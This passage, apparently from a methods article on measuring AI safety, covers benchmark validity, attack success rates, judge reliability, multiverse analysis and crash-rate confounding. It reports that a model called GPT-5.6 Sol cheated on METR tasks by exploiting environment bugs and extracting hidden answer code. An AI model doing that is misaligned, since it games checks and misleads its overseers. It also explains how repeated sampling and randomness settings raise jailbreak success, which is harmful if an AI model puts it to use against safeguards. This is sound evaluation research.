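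When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, the log-loss was 0.293 for the single-trait model and 0.278 for the model with separate traits for direct and contextual requests. The gap had shrunk from 0.064 to 0.015. The two-trait model still did better in every split, but the single-trait model was the two-parameter version that had done so badly on the full set. Stewart and colleagues chose it because it is a special case of the two-trait model, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding a trait. A better single-trait model might have closed more of the gap. They say that the result doesn't establish two distinct constructs.

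There is good evidence for reporting copyright separately, but weaker evidence for splitting the remaining 298 items. Both conclusions depend on the models and judges in the study. The 81 models are a convenience sample, and many come from the same few developers and share training methods, so they provide less evidence than 81 unrelated models would. The judges were language models with their own biases, and a more lenient pass mark could have produced a different pattern. Stewart and colleagues also didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring program, so their finding applies to HELM's version of the benchmark.

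The audit was possible only because HELM publishes every model's score on every item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the science of AI evaluation requires such detailed data, because faults in a benchmark are hard to diagnose without it.

### Comparing equally cautious models from different developers

If a score measures a single trait, two models with the same θ should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. An item shows differential item functioning when models from different groups pass it at different rates despite having the same estimated θ. For example, an arithmetic question about cricket might be harder for pupils who have never seen the game than for pupils who have seen it and are equally good at arithmetic.

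Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal tendency and compared the two developers only within a band. Suppose that in the middle band six of developer X's eight models pass an item, but only one of developer Y's four. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 for X and 1 to 3 for Y, a ratio of 9. The standard Mantel-Haenszel method combines such ratios across the bands. Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference to decide how large a ratio had to be before they flagged an item.

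Matching models on a single HarmBench score flagged 13 of the 398 items. Matching them separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests left only one flag. A second method, which used θ directly instead of bands, flagged 17 items with the single score and 2 with separate matching.

A mixed score can produce such flags by itself. Suppose X trains its models heavily not to reproduce lyrics and Y doesn't. X's models then gain points on the copyright items, so an X model with the same total as a Y model must have done worse on the other items. Requests about phishing will look unusually hard for X's models even if nothing is odd about those requests. Matching models on each of the three types separately removes this effect.

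It can also remove real differences between developers, because the separate scores come from the same items that the analysts are checking. Stewart and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the developers' models behave alike. The groups are small, and related models within each group may have inflated the original count of 13.

Two groups of models can differ in average score without any item showing differential item functioning. Closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, passed 78% of the items on average, while models that anyone can download passed 51%. The same procedure flagged no items in that comparison. The closed models were more likely to refuse overall, but the gap was not clearly larger on any item than would be expected from the overall scores.

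Translation raises the same issue. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, 2026) collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in ten languages. Their version of the formula separates a model's general robustness, the prompt's difficulty in English, the language's overall difficulty, and any remaining difficulty specific to that prompt in that language. This last term is differential item functioning, with languages in place of developers. Translation quality explained only about 1% of its variation, but some of the largest values came from badly mistranslated prompts. A plain failure rate for Swahili would count those mistranslations as model failures.

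### Factor analysis across benchmarks

Researchers can also ask whether several safety benchmarks all measure the same thing. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved factors that could account for the correlations between benchmark scores. A benchmark's loading on a factor describes how closely its scores follow that factor. If one factor explains all the correlations, the correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. If the observed correlations are far from any such set of products, one factor isn't enough.

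Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks for *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). They used the two-parameter formula to estimate each model's θ on each benchmark, then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete results.

One factor explained 47% of the variance in these estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The one-factor solution also fitted the correlations badly. Its error on a standard index was 0.32, and analysts usually want less than 0.06. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three factors.

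| Factor, as they named it | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | Large language models, or a fine-tuned one |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching fixed phrases |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The tested models that refused more harmful requests therefore also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

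A second factor is needed to account for benchmarks like TruthfulQA, because truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01). A negative correlation alone wouldn't require a second factor, since benchmarks can sit at opposite ends of one scale.

Averaging HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard partly cancels out gains and losses, because stricter models tend to score higher on the first two and lower on the third. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to reproduce the ranking from this average with 25 well-chosen items, and their ranking correlated at 0.79 with the full one. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing harmless requests earned points, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is a better measure of a single trait, but it measures strictness rather than safety.

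The number and meaning of the factors are uncertain. One of the usual criteria favoured two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm result. They also warn that the factor names are summaries, not validated constructs. For instance, Do-Not-Answer tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, but it is in the truthfulness group.

The three factors also line up with three ways of scoring responses (right-hand column of the table), so some of the separation between them may come from the scoring rather than the model's behaviour. With only eight benchmarks this could be coincidence, but other researchers have found a similar effect in a larger set of benchmarks.

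Zhang and colleagues, however, concluded that safety is mainly one-dimensional, meaning that models that refuse one type of harm generally refuse the others. They compared the eigenvalues of their response data, which measure how much of the variation each successive dimension captures. On MultiJail, their main dataset, the first dimension captured 7.37 times as much variation as the second. On another dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, just above their threshold of 3, and they call that result borderline. The sample of models was also small, since the 61 test-takers on MultiJail were 16 models run at different randomness settings.

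This conflicts less with the HarmBench audit than it appears to. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, which gives eigenvalues of 1.785 and 0.215, a ratio of about 8. One dimension can therefore account for most of the variance while a smaller one still matters for some models. Also, both datasets that Zhang and colleagues used consist of harmful requests, so they can't show whether models that refuse those requests also tend to be truthful or to answer harmless questions.

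### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

The study by Zhang and colleagues is one of two by Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong of Stanford University and their collaborators that are due to be presented at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in San Francisco in October 2026, according to TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site. The other, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), compares 56 benchmarks across 53 models. It uses the same two checks that Cronbach and Meehl used on their imaginary anxiety test, convergent and discriminant evidence, but on a much larger scale.

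Desai and colleagues labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as refusal, bias or reasoning, based on what its creators said it measured. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores barely differed or the answer format distorted the results. For the remaining 48, they asked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in the same order, and whether benchmarks with different labels ranked them differently.

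Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between rankings were close to zero or negative. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks had the opposite problem, correlating about as well across the two categories as within them. Desai and colleagues don't take the weak correlations as proof that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because two teams may reasonably mean different things by "bias". But a buyer can't assume that a model that did well on one bias benchmark would do well on another.

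The way a benchmark scores responses sometimes mattered more than its subject. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues estimated how strongly a shared label and a shared format each predicted similar rankings. They divided formats into multiple choice, free text with an exact-match check, and free text with a language-model judge. The coefficient was 0.138 for the label and 0.275 for the format. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with a language-model judge and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label no longer helped predict similarity. Similarly, a benchmark's results for gender bias resembled its own results for racial bias more than another benchmark's results for gender bias.

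If two safety tests use the same kind of judge, they may agree because of the judge, so their agreement doesn't necessarily confirm the result.

### What BBQ measures

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is the best-known case in the study. Desai and colleagues quote a typical item: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The options are Maria, John and "not answerable". The correct answer is "not answerable", because the passage says nothing about strength. BBQ's creators designed the item so that a model relying on stereotypes would choose John.

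According to TecnoAndroid, Koyejo argues that a prejudiced model that detects the trap will choose the neutral answer and pass, while an unprejudiced model that misses the trap will fail and testers will call it biased.

The rankings support him, since BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly on average with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Ai2 reached the same conclusion with different models and a different method, finding that BBQ correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Ai2's models all date from March 2025 or earlier, but Desai and colleagues' main results held for models released before and after October 2024.

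Although accuracy on BBQ correlates with reasoning, it may still contain information about bias. A model that picks John has given a stereotyped answer, whatever the cause. The direction of the errors can help separate bias from poor reading, since an unbiased model that reads poorly should pick Maria about as often as John. BBQ has a separate bias score that accounts for direction, but developers more often report accuracy. According to Desai and colleagues, accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. If accuracy mostly reflects reasoning, a developer could improve its published bias result by making the model better at reading comprehension, without changing how the model treats women or older people.

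### When a composite is useful without a single trait

A score made of unrelated parts can still be useful. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess the condition of newborn babies. It adds points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. These signs need not rise and fall together, and using the score doesn't require believing that one hidden trait causes all five. The score is an index, defined by its components, whereas a single-trait score is supposed to reflect something that produces the responses.

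By the same argument, a company could define safety as a list of separate behaviours and add up the results. Low correlations between the parts would then be no objection. Salaudeen and colleagues' kinds of evidence include structural validity, which is whether an evaluation's structure matches that of its construct. An index matches a construct that has several independent parts. The evaluator still has to justify which parts to include and how to weight them.

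Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank models on overall safety, and that for some purposes this is enough. Ai2 found that its own multi-trait method did slightly worse than a benchmark's average score when the aim was to rank models by their predicted performance on randomly chosen unseen items.

An index can therefore show that one model did better than another on a stated mix of behaviours with stated weights. If someone has also shown that the total predicts a result people care about, such as confirmed misuse after release, a company can use it to decide which models need closer review. Doctors can use a low Apgar score in a similar way, as a reason to examine the baby and see which sign is poor.

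A higher score on an index doesn't show that a model is safer in every respect, or in any particular one. It also gives little basis for predicting behaviour that the index doesn't cover. If refusals of phishing requests and weapons requests reflect the same trait, a good result on one is some evidence about the other. The parts of an index have no such link, and a rise in the total doesn't show which behaviour improved.

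The two hypothetical models both scored 75% on HarmBench, and a publisher and a bank could both quote that figure correctly. But to choose between the models, the publisher would need their copyright results and the bank would need their phishing results.

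## Would another reasonable test set-up give a different answer?

The two hypothetical HarmBench models both scored 75% with one response per request. Another team might allow ten responses per request, or use a stricter judge, and get different scores for the same models.

Attack success rates show most clearly how much the choice of test set-up matters. Developers and researchers use them to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard works.

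### What an attack success rate estimates

An attack success rate is usually the share of goals that testers achieved, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Testers start with a list of goals, such as getting a model to write a phishing email, and may make several attempts at each one. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore define the estimand by success criteria, a distribution of goals, conditions and an aggregation rule. The first three correspond to the parts of the company's definition of safety: what counts as a failure, which requests matter and under what conditions. The aggregation rule turns all the attempts at one goal into a single success or failure.

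They say that two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the two estimands (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately measures its own estimand (measurement validity). Comparing a one-attempt rate with a ten-attempt rate is incoherent, like comparing two-year with three-year survival in their medical example. If both teams allow ten attempts but the judge is often wrong, the comparison is coherent but the measurements aren't valid.

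The choice of prompts can also undermine validity. Chu and colleagues (2024) wrote 160 prompts that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, and in some categories models complied with 80% to 94% of them at the first attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts, they found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. There were ten prompts about political activities, and they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. A model that answers most of these prompts may therefore still be safe.

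### One attempt or many

Suppose two systems each fail on 10% of single attempts. System C has a 10% chance of failing on every prompt. System D always fails on one prompt in ten and never fails on the others. If a prompt has failure probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For System C, ten attempts give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. For System D, extra attempts make no difference.

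| Attempts per prompt | System C | System D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 10% |

These two systems are the extreme cases. A system with a one-attempt rate of 10% can have a ten-attempt rate between 10% and 65%, depending on how its failures are spread over the prompts. Readers therefore can't convert one rate into the other without results for each prompt.

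The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. A system that always fails on two prompts in ten has twice System C's failure rate after one attempt (20% against 10%) but less than a third of it after ten (20% against 65%). Both rankings are correct, because the one-attempt rate describes what happens to people who ask once and the ten-attempt rate describes what someone can get by persisting.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that Huang and colleagues (2023) had compared two methods using different test procedures. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. For their own method, they generated 392 responses to each prompt and judged only the one that looked most successful. For the older method, they generated a single response to each prompt. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would include at least one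 success 98% of the time.

Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some decoding settings, which control how a model picks each next word, make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with 100 prompts and two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They generated 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 combinations of settings. The one-attempt success rate stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the output more random.

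The results for individual prompts explain the difference. With more randomness, the chance of success fell for many prompts, but for others it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average. But over 49 attempts, a small chance on many prompts leads to at least one success on far more prompts than a large chance on a few, so the models had become less like System D and more like System C.

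Chu and colleagues compared methods that made about 50 attempts per prompt with a baseline of one response to the unaltered prompt. For one Llama 2 model, the baseline was 31% and the best method reached 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unaltered prompt at a high temperature and got 83%. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the best method's apparent advantage probably came from the extra attempts.

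*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for jailbreaking a model, which means trying to get it to do something it would normally refuse. On one model, a method that had led another by 32 percentage points fell 50 points behind when both could produce at most five responses per request. The researchers had also changed how the first method organised its attempts, so they can't attribute the whole reversal to the limit.

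*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, avoided comparing figures from different papers when differences in procedure changed the quantity being estimated. It recommends that testers fix the number of attempts before they begin, which makes it harder for a developer to run a test with one, ten and fifty attempts and publish whichever result looks best.

### How much depends on the judge?

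Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model. With one response per request, two judges found no failures. With 100 responses per request, one judge reported a failure rate of 100% and the other 50%.

The 100% figure came from a judge that was a keyword search, which counts a response as a failure unless it contains a phrase from a list of refusals. The other judge was a language model that assessed whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was. Some of the 100 responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. A keyword search counts these as failures, and generating 100 responses per request makes at least one such mistake more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 acceptable responses about 63% of the time.

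The same two judges disagreed even more about one of the jailbreak methods. Across 150 combinations of request and model, the keyword search counted 144 successes and the language model counted 4. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request. But they didn't check the language-model judge against human labels, so its lower count may not be correct.

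A language-model judge's grades depend on its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used each version to grade the same responses from six models to all 400 HarmBench requests. Across the 12 versions, DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%.

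Zhang deliberately varied two features of the instructions: whether the judge assessed a response claim by claim or as a whole, and whether the instructions described the judge as an expert. These features mattered less than the exact wording. The average gap between a model's highest and lowest rates was 13.4 percentage points across all 12 versions of the instructions, and 10.8 points among versions that differed only in phrasing.

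Most of the difference came from copyright requests, whose rate moved by 39.6 points when the judge's instructions changed. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. The wording of those instructions therefore matters more to a publisher using HarmBench than to a bank concerned with phishing, since the rate for cybercrime requests moved by only 3.5 points.

Some rankings were more stable than the rates. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful-response rate under all 12 versions. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had closer rates, and their order depended on the version. GLM-5 had the higher rate under one version (7.9% against 5.8%) and the lower rate under another (15.0% against 16.8%). Zhang had no human labels to show which version was most accurate, and concludes only that a benchmark is under-specified if it does not fix the judge's wording.

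A judge can also give different verdicts when the same test is repeated. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, studied Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a judge compares two models' answers and picks the better one. Arena-Hard measures quality rather than safety, but safety testers use similar judges. Yorke kept 500 prompts and both models' answers fixed, switched off the judge's randomness setting and ran the test three times. The total score moved by about one point out of 100, but on average 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between runs.

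Most of these changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. The total is therefore stable enough to compare these two models, but anyone using the individual verdicts to choose responses for a safety review would get a noticeably different list from each run.

The judge became far more repeatable when Yorke told it to give only a verdict, without reasoning first. Just 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But this judge declared ties on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% for the default judge, and the experiment doesn't show whether it was more accurate.

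### Correcting for the judge's errors

Testers can estimate the true failure rate if they know how often a judge makes mistakes. They need its sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and its specificity (the share of acceptable responses it passes).

Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 1,000 responses, 20 are real failures and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 5% of the 980 acceptable responses, which is 49. The total is 67, so the testers report a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and 49 of the 67 flagged responses are acceptable. In general,

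reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the formula gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges.

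*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula needs a judge that does better than random guessing. If the judge flags acceptable responses at the same rate as real failures, the denominator is zero. If the judge is only slightly better, the denominator is tiny, and small errors in the other figures produce large errors in the result.

Even with a good judge, small errors can distort the correction when failures are rare. Testers have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample of responses that people have labelled. If they estimate a specificity of 93% when the true value is 95%, the corrected failure rate in the example is about −0.4%, which is impossible. An error of two points would not be unusual with 200 acceptable responses in the sample.

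Comparisons between systems are harder still, because a judge may make different errors on each. Suppose a second model also fails on 2% of requests, but its writing style confuses the judge and lowers the judge's specificity to 90%. Its reported failure rate is 11.6%. If the testers correct both models' rates using the judge's specificity on the first model, they get 2% for the first and 7.8% for the second. The true difference is zero, but the correction has increased the measured difference from 4.9 to 5.8 percentage points.

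Even a judge with the same overall accuracy on two systems can bias the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true attack success rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected reported rates are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge misses more real successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

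Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which the correction made a comparison much worse. Two models answered biology questions with known answers, so Fiedler could check the judge's estimates against the truth. Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 by 4.8 percentage points. One judge's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same sensitivity and specificity put it 33 points behind, and every value in the 95% interval, from 19 to 49 points behind, had the wrong model ahead.

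The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers. A judge that guesses at random has a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1, and this judge's added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen. When Fiedler estimated sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, the same formula gave an interval too wide to be useful. A different method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 15 points.

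Fiedler recommends that testers report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and make a weaker claim when the judge is poor or its errors differ between models. This reduces the main advantage of automatic judging, because people must label some responses from every model compared.

### How METR's estimate depended on the treatment of cheating

The definition of success can matter just as much in tests of what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It summarises such tests with the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

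GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
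| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets the desired result by any means. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

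The time horizon measures capability, not safe behaviour, but evaluators use it when judging risk. A model that can complete very long research tasks might be able to automate AI development, which is one of the dangers that OpenAI's safety framework covers. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate from its usual method, readers would have had no reason to suspect it was so fragile.

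### Running every defensible version of a test

METR varied one choice, but most tests involve several. Social scientists face the same problem when they analyse data, and they have developed a procedure for it. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to display the results, traces the name "multiverse analysis" to Steegen and colleagues, who proposed in 2016 that researchers repeat an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. Specification-curve analysis, from Simonsohn and colleagues, follows much the same steps:

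1. List the choices involved in producing the result, and the defensible options for each.
2. Combine the options in every possible way, leaving out combinations that make no sense.
3. Run the test or analysis for each combination.
4. Report all the results, and show which choices go with high or low ones.

For the company's refusal test, the list might contain three versions of the judge's instructions, two judge models and two ways of treating verdicts the software can't read, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications. Suppose the refusal rate ranges from 84% to 93%. The company can say that its assistant refused more than 80% of the requests under every specification, but not that it refused more than 90%. A specification curve arranges the 12 results from lowest to highest and shows which options produced each one. If the six lowest results all come from the same judge model, the company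 knows which judge to check against human labels.

The number of attempts doesn't belong on that list, because one-attempt and ten-attempt rates estimate different quantities. A single range covering both would mix the real difference between those quantities with uncertainty about how to measure each one. The company should make a separate curve for each number of attempts.

Researchers have begun to apply the procedure to language models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses it to test whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, the software that lets it work in several steps or alongside other models, instead of answering a prompt directly. The main analysis combines three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating responses that couldn't be parsed, which gives 18 specifications. A further exploratory analysis has 384 specifications.

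The 18 specifications produced 54 comparisons between a scaffold and direct prompting. When the researchers changed how they calculated the standard errors, 13 of the 54 became statistically significant. Most of the 13 showed lower safety with a scaffold, but two showed higher safety. The 18 specifications did not vary the method for calculating standard errors, which shows that a specification curve can miss an important source of variation if researchers leave it out of the choices they test.

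*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports a much larger curve, covering 2,430 configurations of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull later estimates towards it. The results range from a reversed effect to one well above what is typical in people, so a researcher could report almost any conclusion by choosing the right configuration. But the configurations include nine models and five questions, so part of the range may reflect real differences between models or between questions, rather than uncertainty about a single quantity.

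### Are all specifications equally defensible?

The main objection to these methods is that they can treat bad specifications as equal to good ones. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored the same model on the same multiple-choice questions in four ways, one of which gave a score of 21.10%, about what random guessing would achieve. That method took the letter the model was most likely to write first as its answer, but the prompt format didn't reliably make the model begin with a letter. The score reflected this mismatch rather than how much the model knew. Including it in a specification curve would make the model's ability look far more uncertain than it is.

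If testers use both a keyword search that counts nonsense as a successful attack and a judge that agrees closely with human experts, the truth is unlikely to lie halfway between the two results. An average over specifications also depends on which ones the testers list. Adding five slightly different keyword searches would pull the average towards their result without adding any evidence.

According to *IPMAN*, scholars disagree about what such an analysis is for. Some focus on the estimates and treat a wide range as a sign that a finding isn't robust. Others focus on the specifications, to learn which choices change the result and whether those choices are sound. *IPMAN* reports that scholars tend to favour the second approach, but argues that the usual charts don't support it well. The second approach is also more useful for safety scores, because a wide range caused by one faulty judge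 is a reason to replace the judge, while a wide range caused by several good judges is a reason to make a weaker claim.

Removing weak specifications requires judgement, which can be abused. A developer might find a justification for excluding the judges that give its model poor scores. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) notes that a traditional specification curve reflects one analyst's view of which analyses are free of major errors. In the paper's experiment, AI agents with opposing personas received the same data on immigration and welfare. They explored different sets of analyses and then selected results that suited their personas.

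Yorke recommends choosing a small set of plausible alternatives in advance and running each more than once. Four judges, each checked against human labels before anyone has seen the models' scores, would be more informative than thousands of combinations that nobody has examined. They would also require much less grading, since every additional judge has to grade all the responses again.

Agreement between the specifications still wouldn't establish that the score is valid. All 12 of Zhang's versions graded the same responses to the same requests, with one response per request. If those requests were unlike anything real users send, all 12 rates would have the same fault, and a narrow range wouldn't reveal it.

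## Could a variable left out of the comparison explain the result?

Suppose the company's assistant fails less often than a rival's under every reasonable judge and prompt format. If only the company's assistant ran behind a filter that blocks harmful prompts, the filter could explain the whole difference, though the company would probably credit its training. The filter would be an omitted variable in the comparison, and grading the responses again would never reveal it.

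The best-documented cases of this problem come from driving software. Carmakers publish crash rates to argue that their systems are safer than human drivers, and researchers have measured some of the variables those comparisons leave out.

### How large is the error?

In an invented example, a driving aid has no effect on safety. There are 0.2 crashes per million miles on freeways and 0.8 on other roads, with or without the aid. Drivers mostly switch it on when they reach a freeway, so 95% of aided miles are on freeways, compared with 45% of unaided miles.

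| | Freeway share | Crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aid on | 95% | 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23 |
| Aid off | 45% | 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.53 |

The crash rate is 57% lower with the aid on, and all of that comes from the roads.

The size of the error follows from a short derivation. Let D = 1 for aided miles and 0 for unaided ones, and let Z = 1 on freeways and 0 elsewhere. Write the crash rate as

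Y = α + βD + γZ + error,

where β is the true effect of the aid on a given kind of road and γ is the effect of being on a freeway. If p₁ is the freeway share of aided miles and p₀ the share of unaided miles, and the error averages zero in both groups, the average rates are

- aid on: α + β + γp₁
- aid off: α + γp₀

An analyst who leaves out road type just subtracts one average from the other and gets

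β + γ(p₁ − p₀).

The short comparison gives the true effect plus a bias. The bias is the omitted variable's effect on the outcome multiplied by how much that variable differs between the groups. In the example, β = 0, γ = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and p₁ − p₀ = 0.50. The bias is therefore −0.6 × 0.50 = −0.30, which equals the observed difference, 0.23 − 0.53.

Because the bias is a product, it disappears if either part is zero. Road type would cause no bias if aided and unaided drivers used freeways equally, however dangerous other roads were. Car colour can differ between the groups without causing bias, provided that it has no effect on crashes. The formula also gives the sign of the bias. Here, freeway driving lowers crashes and is more common in the aided group, so omitting it makes the aid look safer than it is. If drivers used the aid mainly in fog, the bias would make the aid look less safe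 than it is and could hide a real benefit.

The bias can also reverse a result. Suppose the aid raises the crash rate by 10% on every road, to 0.22 on freeways and 0.88 elsewhere. The overall rate with the aid on is then 0.253, which is still 52% below 0.53. Collecting data from more miles wouldn't remove the bias, because the formula doesn't include the sample size.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot controls steering, speed and braking while the driver supervises. From July 2018 to March 2021 Tesla published quarterly figures for the distance its cars travelled between crashes, with Autopilot on and with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. On average, the crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) estimated how much of that gap came from differences in the roads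 driven.

Tesla didn't break its figures down by road type, so Goodall took those numbers from two other studies. One followed 28 vehicles, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, and much of its data came from around Boston. In that study, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of miles without Autopilot. The other study recorded 3,500 drivers across the United States, who crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall counted roads with limits of at least 55 miles per hour as freeways and assumed that the 2.01 ratio held for Tesla drivers.

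Adjusting for road type reduced Autopilot's advantage in the first quarter of 2021 from 51% to 22%. Autopilot's overall rate that quarter was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is its crash rate on freeways, its rate on other roads is 2.01f, and its overall rate is 0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f, or 1.07f. That makes f about 22.3 and the rate on other roads about 44.9. Goodall combined these two rates in the national proportions, 28% freeway and 72% other roads, and got 38.6. The same steps raised the rate without Autopilot only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5.

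The adjustment reduced Autopilot's average advantage over all 11 quarters from 43% to 10%, and in two of those quarters Autopilot had the higher adjusted crash rate. With these road shares, Autopilot would have appeared to cut crashes by about 37% even if it had no effect.

Goodall separately adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, 0.7% were aged 16 to 24, compared with 12% of licensed American drivers, and drivers of that age crash about twice as often as average. Reweighting Tesla's figures to the national age mix raised the reported crash rates by about 11%. This adjustment matters when comparing Tesla drivers with the general public, but it raises the rates with and without Autopilot alike. It therefore does not explain the gap between them, and it would be a mistake to subtract the 11% from the 10%.

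The 10% advantage assumes that other roads were 2.01 times as dangerous as freeways for Tesla drivers. The same arithmetic would leave no advantage if they were 2.3 times as dangerous, and an advantage of about 26% if they were 1.5 times as dangerous. Goodall also points out that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, when the risk of a crash is higher. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the driver switched it off less than five seconds earlier, which probably removes only part of the resulting bias.

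### The regulator's 40% claim

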